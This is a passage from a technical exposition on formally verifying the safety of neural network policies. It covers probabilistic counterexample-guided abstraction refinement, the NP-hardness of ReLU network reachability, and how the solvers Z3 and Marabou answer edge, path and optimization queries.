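When a single path is spurious, the verifier can refine the abstraction with the same predicates as before. When only the set is spurious, the start group is too coarse. It contains start states with different unsafe paths, and the abstraction adds up all their paths, so new predicates have to separate these states. In the example, the predicate x ≤ 0 is enough. Every group then contains a single state, the abstract maximum falls from 0.63 to 0.41, and the abstraction proves the policy safe for both p = 0.5 and p = 0.415.

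### How probabilistic CEGAR handles sets without a policy

Hermanns and colleagues extended the refinement loop to random outcomes in 2008, for systems without a policy. They had to handle only the two sources that come from the transitions.

For each path, the method computes a formula that describes the path's start states, working backwards from the unsafe condition as in the refinement for single paths. For a set of paths, it weights each formula by its path's probability and looks for the start state that maximizes the total weight of the satisfied formulas. This is a MaxSMT problem, and its solution is R(U).

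The paths outside U also matter. Suppose the abstract counterexample has a total unsafety probability T. The difference between T and the sum of the probabilities in U is the unused probability, written ε. Hermanns and colleagues draw two conclusions from it:

- If R(U) > p, the counterexample is realizable.
- If R(U) + ε ≤ p, it is spurious. Even if the best start state allowed every path outside U, its total would not exceed p.

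If R(U) is greater than p − ε but not greater than p, the set does not decide the question. The verifier then adds more paths, which makes ε smaller. This usually leads to an answer eventually, but if the probabilities of infinitely many realizable paths add up to exactly p and there are also infinitely many spurious paths, every finite set leaves the question open. The search therefore needs a stopping rule. Hermanns and colleagues skip spurious paths until they have found a number set in advance by the user, and then refine the abstraction.

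To remove a spurious path, Hermanns and colleagues derive a predicate from the contradiction in its constraints. If the paths are realizable but R(U) is too small, they compare the start conditions that the best start state satisfies with those it does not, and look for a predicate that separates the two. In the three-path example, A and C together require x = 0 and B requires x = 1, so x ≤ 0 would separate them. They call this choice a heuristic because the new predicate does not always remove the counterexample.

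One of their examples is a small program that counts i up to a number N greater than 2. Each step increases i with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, it leaves i unchanged and enters a bad state if i = N − 1. The true probability of reaching a bad state is 0.1, because the program takes only one step at i = N − 1. The first abstraction gave a maximum probability of 1, above the limit of 0.3. Its most probable unsafe path, with probability 0.81, was spurious. After one refinement, with the predicate i < N − 1, the abstraction proved the property.

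The method also worked on larger systems, though it was not always faster than direct computation. For a wireless network protocol with 12.6 million states, the model checker PRISM took 302 seconds and the loop took 88, analyzing 604 paths with an abstraction of about 34,000 states. For a retransmission protocol with about 10,000 states, PRISM took 26 seconds and the loop took 91, apparently because nearly every detail of the system mattered. The abstraction guarantees only upper bounds, but on all the finite systems these bounds agreed with PRISM's results.

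*On Abstraction of Probabilistic Systems*, a survey by Dehnert, Gebler and colleagues, describes abstraction as a game between two players. One player makes the choices that exist in the system, and the other makes those that arise only because the abstraction groups states together. Analyzing the game once with the players cooperating and once with them competing gives both a lower and an upper bound, and the gap between the bounds indicates how coarse the abstraction is.

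*Structural Abstraction and Refinement for Probabilistic Programs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) refines its abstraction without using probabilities. The abstraction leaves out what a program's statements compute and keeps only the order in which they can occur and the probabilities of the random branches. The maximum probability of an error in the abstraction is an upper bound on the probability of an error in the program. Standard tools for programs without randomness then identify sequences of statements that are impossible or harmless, and removing these lowers the bound. In a coin-tossing example, the bound falls from 1 to 0.5, the lowest value that holds for every number of tosses.

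### Collecting the three paths

Vinzent and colleagues build on the collection of paths in probabilistic CEGAR, but they refine the abstraction as soon as they find a single spurious path. They also call the MaxSMT solver only when the result could matter. For this purpose the verifier keeps a number M that is never smaller than R(U). Adding a path can increase R(U) by at most the path's own probability, so the verifier increases M by that amount and waits until M exceeds p. In the example, with p = 0.4, the collection goes as follows:

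1. At first U is empty and M = 0.
2. The most probable path is A. The transition query finds a run from start state 0, so the verifier adds A, and M = 0.22.
3. M is not above 0.4, so the verifier continues with B. The query finds a run from start state 1, and M = 0.43.
4. M is now above 0.4, and the verifier computes R({A, B}). No start state allows both paths, so the result is 0.22, and M falls back to this value.
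5. The unused probability is 0.63 − 0.43 = 0.20. Since 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42 is greater than 0.4, the counterexample may still be realizable.
6. The verifier adds C, which is transition-realizable from both start states, and M = 0.42.
7. M is above 0.4 again. The verifier computes R({A, B, C}) = 0.42, which exceeds p, and the collection ends.

If C had a probability of 0.17, the fifth step would give 0.22 + 0.17 = 0.39. The verifier could then reject the counterexample without checking C, even though the abstract total of 0.60 would still be far above the limit.

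In the 2026 method, once the probabilities in U add up to more than p, the verifier stops adding paths when the least probable one falls below a fixed value (10⁻⁵ in the experiments). If R(U) is still not above p, the verifier refines the abstraction even though the counterexample may be realizable. This adds at least one round to the loop but cannot lead to a wrong verdict.

None of these queries contains the neural network, so the policy has influenced the result only through the abstraction. After the seventh step, the verifier has found that R(U) is 0.42, but the policy's safety depends on R_π(U). Computing R_π(U) exactly would require maximizing over all start states with a separate copy of the network for every step of every path.

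## Why the exact tests are hard

An exact test for a path needs a copy of the network for every step, but a single copy already makes the problem hard. Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given kind of output is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

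### One decision of the network

The basic problem is to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and whose outputs also satisfy given linear constraints. Checking a single edge of the abstraction is a problem of this kind, because it means deciding whether the policy picks a certain label somewhere in a certain region.

When Guy Katz and colleagues presented their solver Reluplex in 2017, they stated that this problem is NP-complete. The statement is correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a flaw in each half of the original proof.

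One half of the proof has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, but inputs are real numbers, which may need arbitrarily many digits, and their proof didn't show that a short one exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use a certificate that records whether each ReLU is active or outputs zero, which takes 128 bits for a network with 128 hidden neurons. Once these cases are fixed, all the constraints are linear, so linear programming can check them in polynomial time. Their extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also proves that whenever a suitable input exists, a short one does too, so the original certificate also works.

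The other half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as everything else in NP. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. An example with three clauses is

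(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Sälzer and Lange need only one hidden layer. Each clause gets a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − the sum of its three terms), where "not b" counts as 1 − b. The neuron outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

The network also has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The 2017 proof used the function ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for this, with a small constant ε. Its value lies between 0 and ε for every x from 0 to 1, not only for x close to 0 or 1 as the proof assumed, so the function excludes none of them. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), the distance of x from ½. Between 0 and 1, it reaches its maximum of ½ only at the two ends.

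The network's output is the sum of these distances minus the sum of the clause neurons. With four variables it can equal 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true:

| a, b, c, d | sum of distances from ½ | sum of clause neurons | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 (third clause false) | 1 |
| ½, 1, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

A program that could quickly decide whether the output can equal 2 could therefore quickly solve 3SAT.

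The construction is simpler for the policies considered here because their variables are integers. If every variable is either 0 or 1, the distance terms are unnecessary. Let the output for the label go be minus the sum of the clause neurons, and let the output for stop be −½. The policy then picks go exactly in the states that make the formula true. If go leads directly to an unsafe state, the one-step path is policy-realizable exactly when the formula has a solution.

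### Which restrictions make the problem easier

The ReLUs make the exact tests hard. Without them, a network computes a linear function plus a constant, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the usual verification questions then become linear programs. Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem can also be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because a program can then try every combination of active and inactive neurons.

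Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even if all weights and constants in the network are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. The problem also remains hard when the weights are slightly disturbed, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026).

Limiting the number of inputs helps, but only up to a point. In the first hidden layer, each neuron switches between its two cases along a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. With one input, 64 neurons can switch at no more than 64 points, which divide the line into at most 65 intervals. With two inputs there are at most 2,081 regions, and with five about 8.3 million. These numbers are far below the 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) combinations of cases for 64 neurons. A verifier can solve a linear program in each region in turn.

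For a network with d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n neurons in each, going through all the regions takes roughly n^(hd) steps. This is polynomial if d and h are fixed, but each additional input increases the exponent. Some questions about networks, such as whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output, have much better algorithms, in which d affects only a separate factor and the exponent of n stays the same. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such algorithm exists for verification under standard assumptions, even with one hidden layer. If 3SAT takes exponential time, as most researchers believe, going through the regions is essentially the best possible method.

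Verification can be hard even for a network with few inputs if the network is deep. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. Their construction stores a whole truth assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. The layers then read one digit after another and evaluate the clauses. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between numbers that begin with different digits. A ReLU network needs these gaps because its output cannot jump from one value to another. Another part of the network checks that the input is close to a valid encoding.

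The problem can be solved in polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and its complexity is open for two or three. The result for four neurons also holds for a policy with one integer variable, because multiplying the encoded number by 4ⁿ, where n is the number of truth values, gives a whole number, here 29. The variable then needs a range of about 4ⁿ values. If the range is small, as in the one-variable example with its twelve states, a program can try every value.

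### A start state as a certificate

Testing a whole path, like testing one decision, is in NP, because the start state can serve as the certificate. The certificate is short, since each state variable is an integer from a bounded interval. A program can check it by following the path from that state, which takes n evaluations of the network for a path with n steps. A one-step path can already encode 3SAT, so testing a listed path is NP-complete.

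The same certificate works for deciding whether, given a listed set of paths and a limit p, some start state allows paths whose probabilities add up to more than p. Given a start state, the program follows each path in turn, adds up the probabilities of those that reach an unsafe state under the policy, and compares the sum with p. In the example with paths A, B and C and the limit 0.4, the certificate is start state 1, from which B and C succeed. The test for a set is therefore also NP-complete, as long as the input lists every path.

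*Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for agents whose network outputs numbers, such as the force to apply to a pendulum. It showed that deciding whether some start state leads to a given set of states after exactly n steps is NP-complete if the environment is piecewise linear. The certificate is also the start state, but the states consist of real numbers, so the proof sketch has the same gap as the one from 2017. Sälzer and Lange's certificate closes this gap if it also records which linear piece of the environment applies at each step.

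The path test's membership in NP is of limited practical use, because it only means that a "yes" is easy to check once the right start state is found. To answer "no" and prove a path spurious, the verifier has to rule out every start state, and no short certificate for this is known. Most path tests in an exact refinement loop end in "no", because every abstract path except possibly the last one is spurious.

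### How the query grows with the path

With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the 512 ReLUs of a four-step path have 2⁵¹² combinations of cases in principle, or about 10¹⁵⁴.

Most of these combinations are impossible. Once the path has fixed the operators, every later state is a linear function of the start state, such as x₂ = x₀ + 4 after two go steps. The network's outputs determine only whether the policy picks the required label and are not used to compute the next state. The four copies therefore run in parallel on the same start state, like one network with layers four times as wide rather than one that is four times as deep.

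The number of regions therefore grows much more slowly than one would expect from 2⁵¹², but still steeply. For a single hidden layer of 64 neurons and five state variables, one copy has at most about 8.3 million regions. Four copies have 256 neurons and at most about 9 billion regions, roughly a thousand times as many. With ten variables, the maximum for four copies is more than a million times that for one. If the number of variables and layers is fixed, the test remains polynomial in the length of the path, but each additional variable raises the exponent.

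In the systems of Akintunde and colleagues, by contrast, the network's output is the force on the pendulum and directly affects the next state, so each step makes the combined network deeper. Their encoding used about 246 yes-or-no variables per step to select the active cases in the agent's network and in small networks that approximate the pendulum's physics. One step took 0.06 seconds to solve. Eight steps took 77 to 150 seconds, depending on the angle they asked about, which is more than a thousand times as long for an encoding eight times as large.

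### Counting the copies for a set of paths

A query for a set of paths has to follow several runs from the same start state. Runs that have used the same operators with the same random outcomes are in the same state, so they can share a copy of the network. They need separate copies only once their states can differ.

Suppose three four-step paths start in the same state and share their first two decisions. In the first step, all three use the same operator and have the same outcome. In the second step, they again use the same operator, but each has a different outcome and reaches a different state.

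| decision | states in which the policy decides | copies |
|---|---|---|
| first | the common start state | 1 |
| second | one common state | 1 |
| third | one state for each path | 3 |
| fourth | one state for each path | 3 |

This requires 8 copies, compared with 12 for separate encodings. With 128 ReLUs per copy, the query has 1,024 ReLUs instead of 1,536. In general, the query needs one copy for each distinct path prefix after which the policy still has a decision to make, including the empty prefix, which represents the decision in the start state.

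The saving depends on where the paths separate. The paths A, B and C share only the decision to draw, so they need 4 copies instead of 6. Three four-step paths that separate after the first decision need 10 instead of 12. The saving is greatest for loops. Suppose four paths go around the same loop zero, one, two and three times before an unsafe outcome, and each round takes one step. They have 1, 2, 3 and 4 decisions, but the longest path contains all the decisions of the others, so they need 4 copies instead of 10.

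Even with shared copies, a set of paths is still hard to test because many different combinations of paths may exceed the limit p. The solver therefore cannot simply require every path to succeed. It has to search for a start state without fixing in advance which paths are possible from it.

### Difficulties that do not come from the network

Integer variables make the tests hard even without a network. The start condition can be any Boolean combination of linear constraints, so it can encode a 3SAT formula. For variables with the values 0 and 1, the clause "a or b or c" becomes a + b + c ≥ 1, and "not b or c or d" becomes (1 − b) + c + d ≥ 1. The transition query, which ignores the policy, is therefore NP-hard as well. If the variables could take any real value between 0 and 1, setting them all to ½ would give every clause a sum of 1.5 and satisfy the constraints, whether or not the formula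 has a solution. In practice, the transition query is usually the faster one to solve because the guards and start conditions of typical tasks are much simpler than this worst case.

The number of paths is a separate problem. The certificate for a set can be checked quickly relative to the length of the list of paths, but that list can be enormous. In the 2026 experiments of Vinzent and colleagues, some sets contained more than 10,000 paths. If each of 10,000 paths had one decision of its own, even the smallest networks, with 32 ReLUs, would add 320,000 ReLUs to the query. Without a list, a start state may no longer be a useful certificate, because the program may have to follow every run from that state to find the probability of an unsafe state. If each of 30 steps has two possible outcomes, a single start state has more than a billion runs.

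The exact tests check whether at least one suitable start state exists. If the start state were random, the verifier would have to count the start states that lead to an unsafe state, which is harder still. Such counting problems belong to #P, the class of counting versions of problems in NP. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that listing all the safe inputs of a network is #P-hard, because a complete list would also give their number. Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate that number so that the result is always within a constant factor of the true value. The safety property used here needs no such count, because it considers the worst start state.

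The last difficulty is the length of runs. A listed path has a known number of steps, but the original safety question allows runs of any length. Operators can make 30 two-valued variables count in binary, so that a run passes through more than a billion states before it reaches an unsafe one. Such a run is too long to serve as a certificate. A program can follow it while storing only the current state, so for bounded integer variables the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It is also PSPACE-hard, because the operators can simulate any computation that uses that much memory. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger.

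With real-valued variables, no algorithm can answer the unbounded question in every case, even if every action has only one possible outcome. Two real numbers can encode in their digits the whole memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one number for each side of its reading head. Piecewise linear updates can then carry out the machine's steps. Deciding whether the system ever reaches a certain state then requires deciding whether the machine ever halts, which is undecidable. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) presents a method that also handles properties of unlimited duration, but it cannot always reach an answer for systems this general.

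Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable again, but it can still be harder than NP, depending on the property. One run is enough to show that an unsafe state is reachable within k steps. Other properties mix "for some outcome" with "for every outcome", such as whether some first outcome guarantees safety whatever happens next. With b possible outcomes per step, a direct encoding may have to cover bᵏ runs. For neural agents in environments with several possible outcomes, verifying such properties is PSPACE-hard, and the best known upper bound, coNEXPTIME, allows exponentially long certificates for violations.

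For policies without random outcomes, the refinement loop avoids the unbounded question by testing one listed path at a time, and each test is in NP. But the abstract paths can be very long, since n predicates allow up to 2ⁿ groups. The number of rounds can also be exponential, because the only general guarantee is that each round separates at least two concrete states.

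## What solvers can answer

No single solver handles all the queries described so far. Vinzent and colleagues divide them between Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, and Marabou, a solver built for neural networks:

| question | network copies | tool |
|---|---|---|
| Does an operator lead from group A to group B? | none | Z3 |
| Does any run follow this path, ignoring the policy? | none | Z3 |
| What total probability can one start state allow, ignoring the policy? | none | Z3, with MaxSMT |
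| Does the policy take the edge from A to B? | one | Marabou |
| Does the policy follow this path from some start state? | one per step | Marabou |
| Does the policy follow every path in this set from one common start state? | one per distinct decision | Marabou |
| What total probability can one start state allow under the policy? | one per distinct decision | no ready-made optimizer |

### Queries without the network

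Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research, accepts integer variables and any combination of "and", "or" and "not", so the verifier can pass it a transition query unchanged. *Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2025) lists what the solver can return besides a yes or no. If the constraints have a solution, Z3 returns values for the variables. If they have none, it can return a proof and an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that has no solution. For a single go step in the one-variable example, x₀ ≤ 4, x₁ = x₀ + 2 and x₁ ≥ 8 form such a core, and the guard x₀ ≤ 9 is not needed for the contradiction.

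Z3 can also express a ReLU as a choice between two cases. In their 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues tried a version that sent every edge query to Z3 with the whole network included. This version built the abstraction in only a few cases, even though each query contained just one copy of a small network.

### How Marabou handles a network

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that came second in the 2023 competition for neural network verifiers and first among those that run on CPUs. The solver combines bound tightening with case splitting.

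Bound tightening calculates the range of values each neuron can have. In the one-variable example, if x lies between 0 and 4, then z = x − 3 lies between −3 and 1, and h = ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 1. The policy picks go only if h > 1, so it never picks go in this region. The solver can establish this without considering the two cases of the ReLU separately.

In larger networks, simple ranges quickly become too wide. If two neurons both have the value x, with x between 0 and 4, their difference is always 0, but their ranges alone allow anything from −4 to 4. Marabou's default method therefore bounds each neuron by linear expressions in earlier neurons, which preserve some of the relationships between neurons. If the bounds show that a neuron's weighted sum is never negative or never positive, only one case of its ReLU is possible, so the solver can replace the ReLU with a linear constraint.

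For the other neurons, the solver begins with a linear approximation. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, describe the one used in Reluplex, which replaces h = ReLU(z) with the two constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Every true solution satisfies them, but so do some false ones. The solver then proceeds as follows:

1. Solve the linear constraints. If they have no solution, this part of the search is finished.
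2. If there is a solution, check it against the actual ReLUs. If it satisfies all of them, the answer to the query is yes.
3. Otherwise, either adjust the solution or choose a neuron and search its two cases separately, with tighter bounds in each.
4. If every part of the search ends without a solution, the answer is no.

Suppose x may be as large as 5. Then h can be as large as 2, so the bounds no longer rule out h > 1. The linear approximation allows x = 0 with h = 2, although the real network gives h = 0 there. The solver splits on the neuron. If it is inactive, h = 0 and the policy does not pick go. If it is active, h = x − 3, so any x greater than 4 and at most 5 is a solution.

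Marabou 2.0 chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each one contributes to the total violation of the ReLU constraints. It also adds auxiliary variables at the start so that a split changes only variable bounds, without adding equations. Wu and colleagues found that this more than halved the running time of the solver's linear programming component.

Bound tightening also helps explain why queries about the network were typically harder in the 2022 experiments when there were few predicates. With few predicates the groups were large, and a larger group allows wider ranges for the neurons, which leaves the solver more cases to check. Adding predicates increases the number of possible groups but can make each query easier.

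Marabou can also handle path queries, because a query may contain several networks. It tries to infer the layer structure from the constraints. If it can't, it has to search without its network-based bounds, which depend on that structure.

### Integer variables and relaxed tests

Marabou treats the state variables as real numbers. In the last example, it may return x = 5, but it may also return x = 4.5, which is not a state of the system. Vinzent and colleagues call a query with real-valued variables a continuous relaxation of the original query.

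Every integer solution is also a real solution, so if the relaxed query has no solution, the exact query has none either. If Marabou finds a solution to the relaxed query, the verifier can trust it only if the values of the state variables are integers. The neuron values need not be integers.

When the solution contains a fraction, the verifier can continue with a method called branch and bound. It picks a variable with a fractional value and makes two further queries, which exclude that value. For x = 4.5 these are:

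- x ≤ 4, where the policy never picks go, so the answer is no;
- x ≥ 5, where the only remaining value is 5 and the policy picks go, so the answer is yes.

If neither branch has a solution, the exact query has none. For example, if a policy picks go only for values strictly between 4 and 5, the relaxed query has a solution but neither branch does. The branching must end because every variable has finitely many integer values.

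Path queries contain a copy of every state variable for each step, but the solver only needs to branch on the start state. The updates have integer coefficients, so if the start state consists of integers, every later state on the path does too.

The 2022 scheme also uses tests that leave out some of the constraints. For an edge from A to B by an operator with label l, they ask:

- whether the operator leads from A to B when the policy is ignored;
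- whether the policy picks l anywhere in A;
- whether the operator applies anywhere in A;
- whether the policy picks l in a state of A where the operator applies.

A "no" to any of these rules out the edge, but after a "yes" the verifier has to continue, because different states may satisfy different parts of the query. In the first abstraction of the one-variable example, with x ≥ 8 as the only predicate, the policy picks stop in states 0 to 4 and go in states 5 to 7. Asking only about the policy's labels would not show which of these states leads to an unsafe one.

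A "no" can rule out many edges at once. If the policy never picks l in A, the verifier can skip all operators with that label and all groups they might lead to. But each additional test takes time. Vinzent and colleagues always kept the two tests that do not involve the network, because these never hurt performance. In their main experiments, they left out the two tests that check which label the policy picks, because these sometimes saved time and sometimes took more time than they saved.

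The researchers compared several ways to combine relaxed and exact tests:

| method for edge queries that include the network | answers |
|---|---|
| Z3 only | exact |
| relaxed test with Marabou, then Z3 if the answer is yes | exact |
| the same, but Z3 also receives the ReLU cases that Marabou's bounds have settled | exact |
| Marabou with branch and bound | exact |
| relaxed test with Marabou only | may include edges that do not exist |

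Running Marabou first made a large difference because it removed many calls to Z3. Giving Z3 the ReLU cases that Marabou had already settled sometimes helped substantially too. The decisive improvement came from not using Z3 for network queries at all. Branch and bound gave exact answers and was only slightly slower than the relaxed test alone.

The relaxed test alone is enough to prove safety, because any extra edges make the abstraction coarser without removing anything the policy can do. For a path query, it is not enough to prove a policy unsafe, because a solution that starts at x = 4.5 is not a run of the system.

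### Choosing only among applicable actions

Many policies use an applicability filter, which means they pick the label with the largest output among those that have at least one applicable operator. In the one-variable example, go has the largest output at x = 10 and 11, but its guard x ≤ 9 fails there. The filter makes the policy pick stop at these values, where the run would otherwise get stuck.

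The filter makes learning easier, because the network no longer has to learn which actions are possible. It also rules out policies that are safe only because they get stuck. But it makes the queries harder, because for the policy to pick l, every other label l′ must either have a smaller output or have no applicable operator.

Suppose l′ has two operators, with the guards "a and b" and "c and d". Neither applies if

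(not a or not b) and (not c or not d)

Marabou accepts a disjunction only as a list of alternatives, each of which is a conjunction of linear constraints. Rewriting the condition directly in this form gives four alternatives, one for each way to choose a failed constraint from each guard: "not a and not c", "not a and not d", "not b and not c", and "not b and not d". With k operators and m constraints per guard, there are mᵏ alternatives. Eight operators with three constraints each therefore give 6,561 alternatives for just one of the other labels.

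Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid this by writing a separate disjunction for each operator:

- l has the larger output, or not a, or not b
- l has the larger output, or not c, or not d

Together, these are equivalent to the original condition. If l has the larger output, both hold. Otherwise, each guard must contain a failed constraint. There are now k disjunctions with m + 1 alternatives each, so having eight operators with three constraints per operator gives eight disjunctions with four alternatives each.

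Three further changes make the disjunctions easier to solve. All k disjunctions contain the same comparison of the two outputs, so Marabou can use one auxiliary variable for all of them. If an earlier test has shown that an operator never applies in the group, the verifier can drop its disjunction. Marabou can also use its bounds to settle individual constraints. For example, if x lies between 0 and 4 and y between 0 and 3, then x + y ≥ 8 must be false.

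The table gives running times in seconds for two Blocksworld policies that ignore move costs. The filter accounts for runs ending at goal states and added little time.

| method | 4 blocks, 16 neurons per layer | 6 blocks, 32 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| filter, no improvements | 8,550 | not finished |
| filter, separate disjunctions only | 27 | 21,132 |
| filter, all four improvements | 17 | 7,620 |
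| no filter | 5 | 68 |

For the four-block policy, most of the improvement was also possible without separate disjunctions. Using the bounds alone reduced the time to 18 seconds, and dropping inapplicable operators alone reduced it to 24 seconds. For the six-block policy, the verifier finished within the limits of twelve hours and 4 GB only when it used separate disjunctions.

Of the 27 combinations of task and network, the verifier reached a verdict for 7 with the filter and no improvements, and for 18 with the filter and all four improvements. Without the filter it reached 19. The totals do not isolate the effect of the harder queries, because the combinations solved were not always the same and the filter can also change the verdict. The six-block results show that this effect can still be large.

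### Optimization with and without a network

The queries so far determine whether a solution exists, but computing the realizable probability of a set of paths requires finding the best solution. Bjørner and Phan (2014) added optimization to Z3 in *νZ* for users who did not want to maintain their own algorithms on top of the solver. Z3 can maximize linear expressions, solve MaxSMT problems, or combine the two (Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein, *vZ*).

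A MaxSMT problem has constraints that must hold and optional constraints with weights. For a set of paths, the start condition and the start group must hold, and each path adds an optional constraint weighted by its probability.

If the policy were included, each optional constraint would also have to require that the network picks the right label at every step. Z3's language allows this, but Z3 already struggled with yes-or-no queries about a single copy of the network. Vinzent and colleagues note that network solvers have limited support for MaxSMT, and cite Strong and colleagues.

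Strong and colleagues extended Marabou to solve two optimization problems. The first is to find the largest value of a linear function of a network's outputs, for inputs that satisfy given linear constraints. For a network that steers a car, this could be the largest steering error that a small disturbance of the camera image can cause. The second is to find the smallest change to an input that makes the network produce a certain kind of output.

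Their solver searches the ReLU cases as before, but it also solves a linear program at each point to find an upper limit on the objective in that part of the search. If it has already found a solution with the value 9, it can skip a part whose upper limit is 7. The researchers compared this with bisection, which repeatedly uses Marabou to check whether the maximum exceeds some number and halves the remaining range each time. They also tested MIPVerify, which encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be integers.

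The test set had 785 problems, each with a single network of at most 800 ReLUs and a two-hour time limit. MIPVerify solved 469, the extended Marabou 411, and bisection 354. MIPVerify did better than the extended Marabou on images but solved fewer problems on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Together, the three methods solved 522 problems, so about a third remained unsolved even with only one copy of the network.

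The extended Marabou cannot directly express the optimization problem for a weighted set of paths. In the work of Strong and colleagues, all constraints must hold, and the objective is a linear function of one network's outputs. For a set of paths, each constraint is optional and involves several decisions by the policy. The objective is the total weight of the constraints that hold, which jumps whenever the policy changes its choice somewhere on a path.

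### An exact answer from yes-or-no queries

Marabou can still decide exactly whether R_π(U) exceeds p. The constructions below follow from the definitions and are not part of the 2026 method.

Marabou can check whether a set of paths is jointly realizable, meaning that the policy follows every path in the set from one common start state. R_π(U) is greater than p exactly when U has a jointly realizable subset whose probabilities add up to more than p. The verifier only needs to test subsets whose total exceeds p but where removing any one path would bring the total to p or below, because every subset of a jointly realizable set is also jointly realizable.

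For A, B and C with p = 0.4, no single path is enough, but every pair is:

| subset | total probability | jointly realizable under the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.43 | no, since the guards require different start states |
| A, C | 0.42 | no, since the policy picks stop on C from start state 0 |
| B, C | 0.41 | yes, from start state 1 |

The third query proves the policy unsafe. In general, the number of queries can grow exponentially. Suppose there are 20 paths with equal probabilities, and it takes ten of them to exceed p. If any nine are jointly realizable but no ten are, the verifier has to test all 184,756 subsets of ten, because the answer for one does not determine the answer for any other. This is the maximum for 20 paths with any probabilities, because by Sperner's theorem, a collection of subsets of n elements in which none contains another has at most as many members as there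 are subsets of size n/2, rounded down.

Z3 can help choose the subsets. It first finds the subset with the highest total probability, ignoring the policy, and Marabou tests it. If Marabou rejects it, the verifier adds the constraint that these paths cannot all be chosen together, and Z3 looks for the next best subset. In the example, Z3 proposes A and C, which Marabou rejects, and then B and C, which it accepts. This takes two queries instead of three and shows that R_π(U) is exactly 0.41. If Z3's best total falls to p or below, the verifier can stop, because R_π(U) cannot exceed p.

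This search can need more queries in the worst case because it starts with large subsets, and rejecting a large subset rules out very little. In the case with 20 paths, it could need 616,666 queries. Real sets can contain more than 10,000 paths, and even 10,000 paths form almost 50 million pairs.

The verifier could also put the whole question into a single query. It would give each path σ a variable w and add the disjunction

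(w = Pr(σ) and the path's conditions hold) or w = 0

together with the constraint that all these variables add up to more than p. Marabou accepts such disjunctions if the conditions are conjunctions of linear constraints. The query would need the network copies for every path in U, however, and one additional disjunction per path. This replaces a potentially huge number of moderately sized queries with one enormous query.

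### Wrong answers and proofs

The procedures above are exact if the solver makes no errors. Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle lead to a wrong answer. Solvers that use exact arithmetic avoid this but reportedly scale poorly in comparison, as Strong and colleagues note.

The consequences depend on the query:

| wrong answer | consequence |
|---|---|
| "no" for an edge | the abstraction lacks something the policy can do, so a proof of safety may be wrong |
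| "yes" for an edge | the abstraction has an extra edge and may need more refinement |
| "no" for a path | the verifier misses a real unsafe run and refines unnecessarily |
| "yes" for a path | the verifier may report a safe policy as unsafe |

A program can check a "yes" by taking the state the solver returned, applying the operators and running the network, which would expose a false "unsafe" verdict. A "no" comes with no state to check, and a wrong "no" for an edge is the only one of these errors that can make an unsafe policy appear safe.

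When Marabou 2.0 answers no, it can produce a proof. The proof is a tree that follows the solver's case splits. At the end of each branch, it combines the linear equations into a single equation that the bounds on the variables cannot satisfy. For example, suppose the question is whether the policy picks go, which requires h > 1, for some x ≤ 4. In the active case, the equation is h − x = −3, but h > 1 and x ≤ 4 imply that h − x > −3. In the inactive case, h = 0, which contradicts h > 1. A separate checker can confirm these calculations without repeating the search.

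In 2024, Marabou's proof production worked with only some of its other functions and not with parallel solving. The proof checker could also contain errors, and Wu and colleagues mention a formally verified, precise version as work in progress. With branch and bound, a complete proof would need a separate certificate for each branch that ends in "no".

A correct proof applies to the network as a mathematical function, but the program that runs the policy rounds its results. If two outputs are almost equal, the rounded result may give a different label from the one in the proof.

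### Policies that are easier to query

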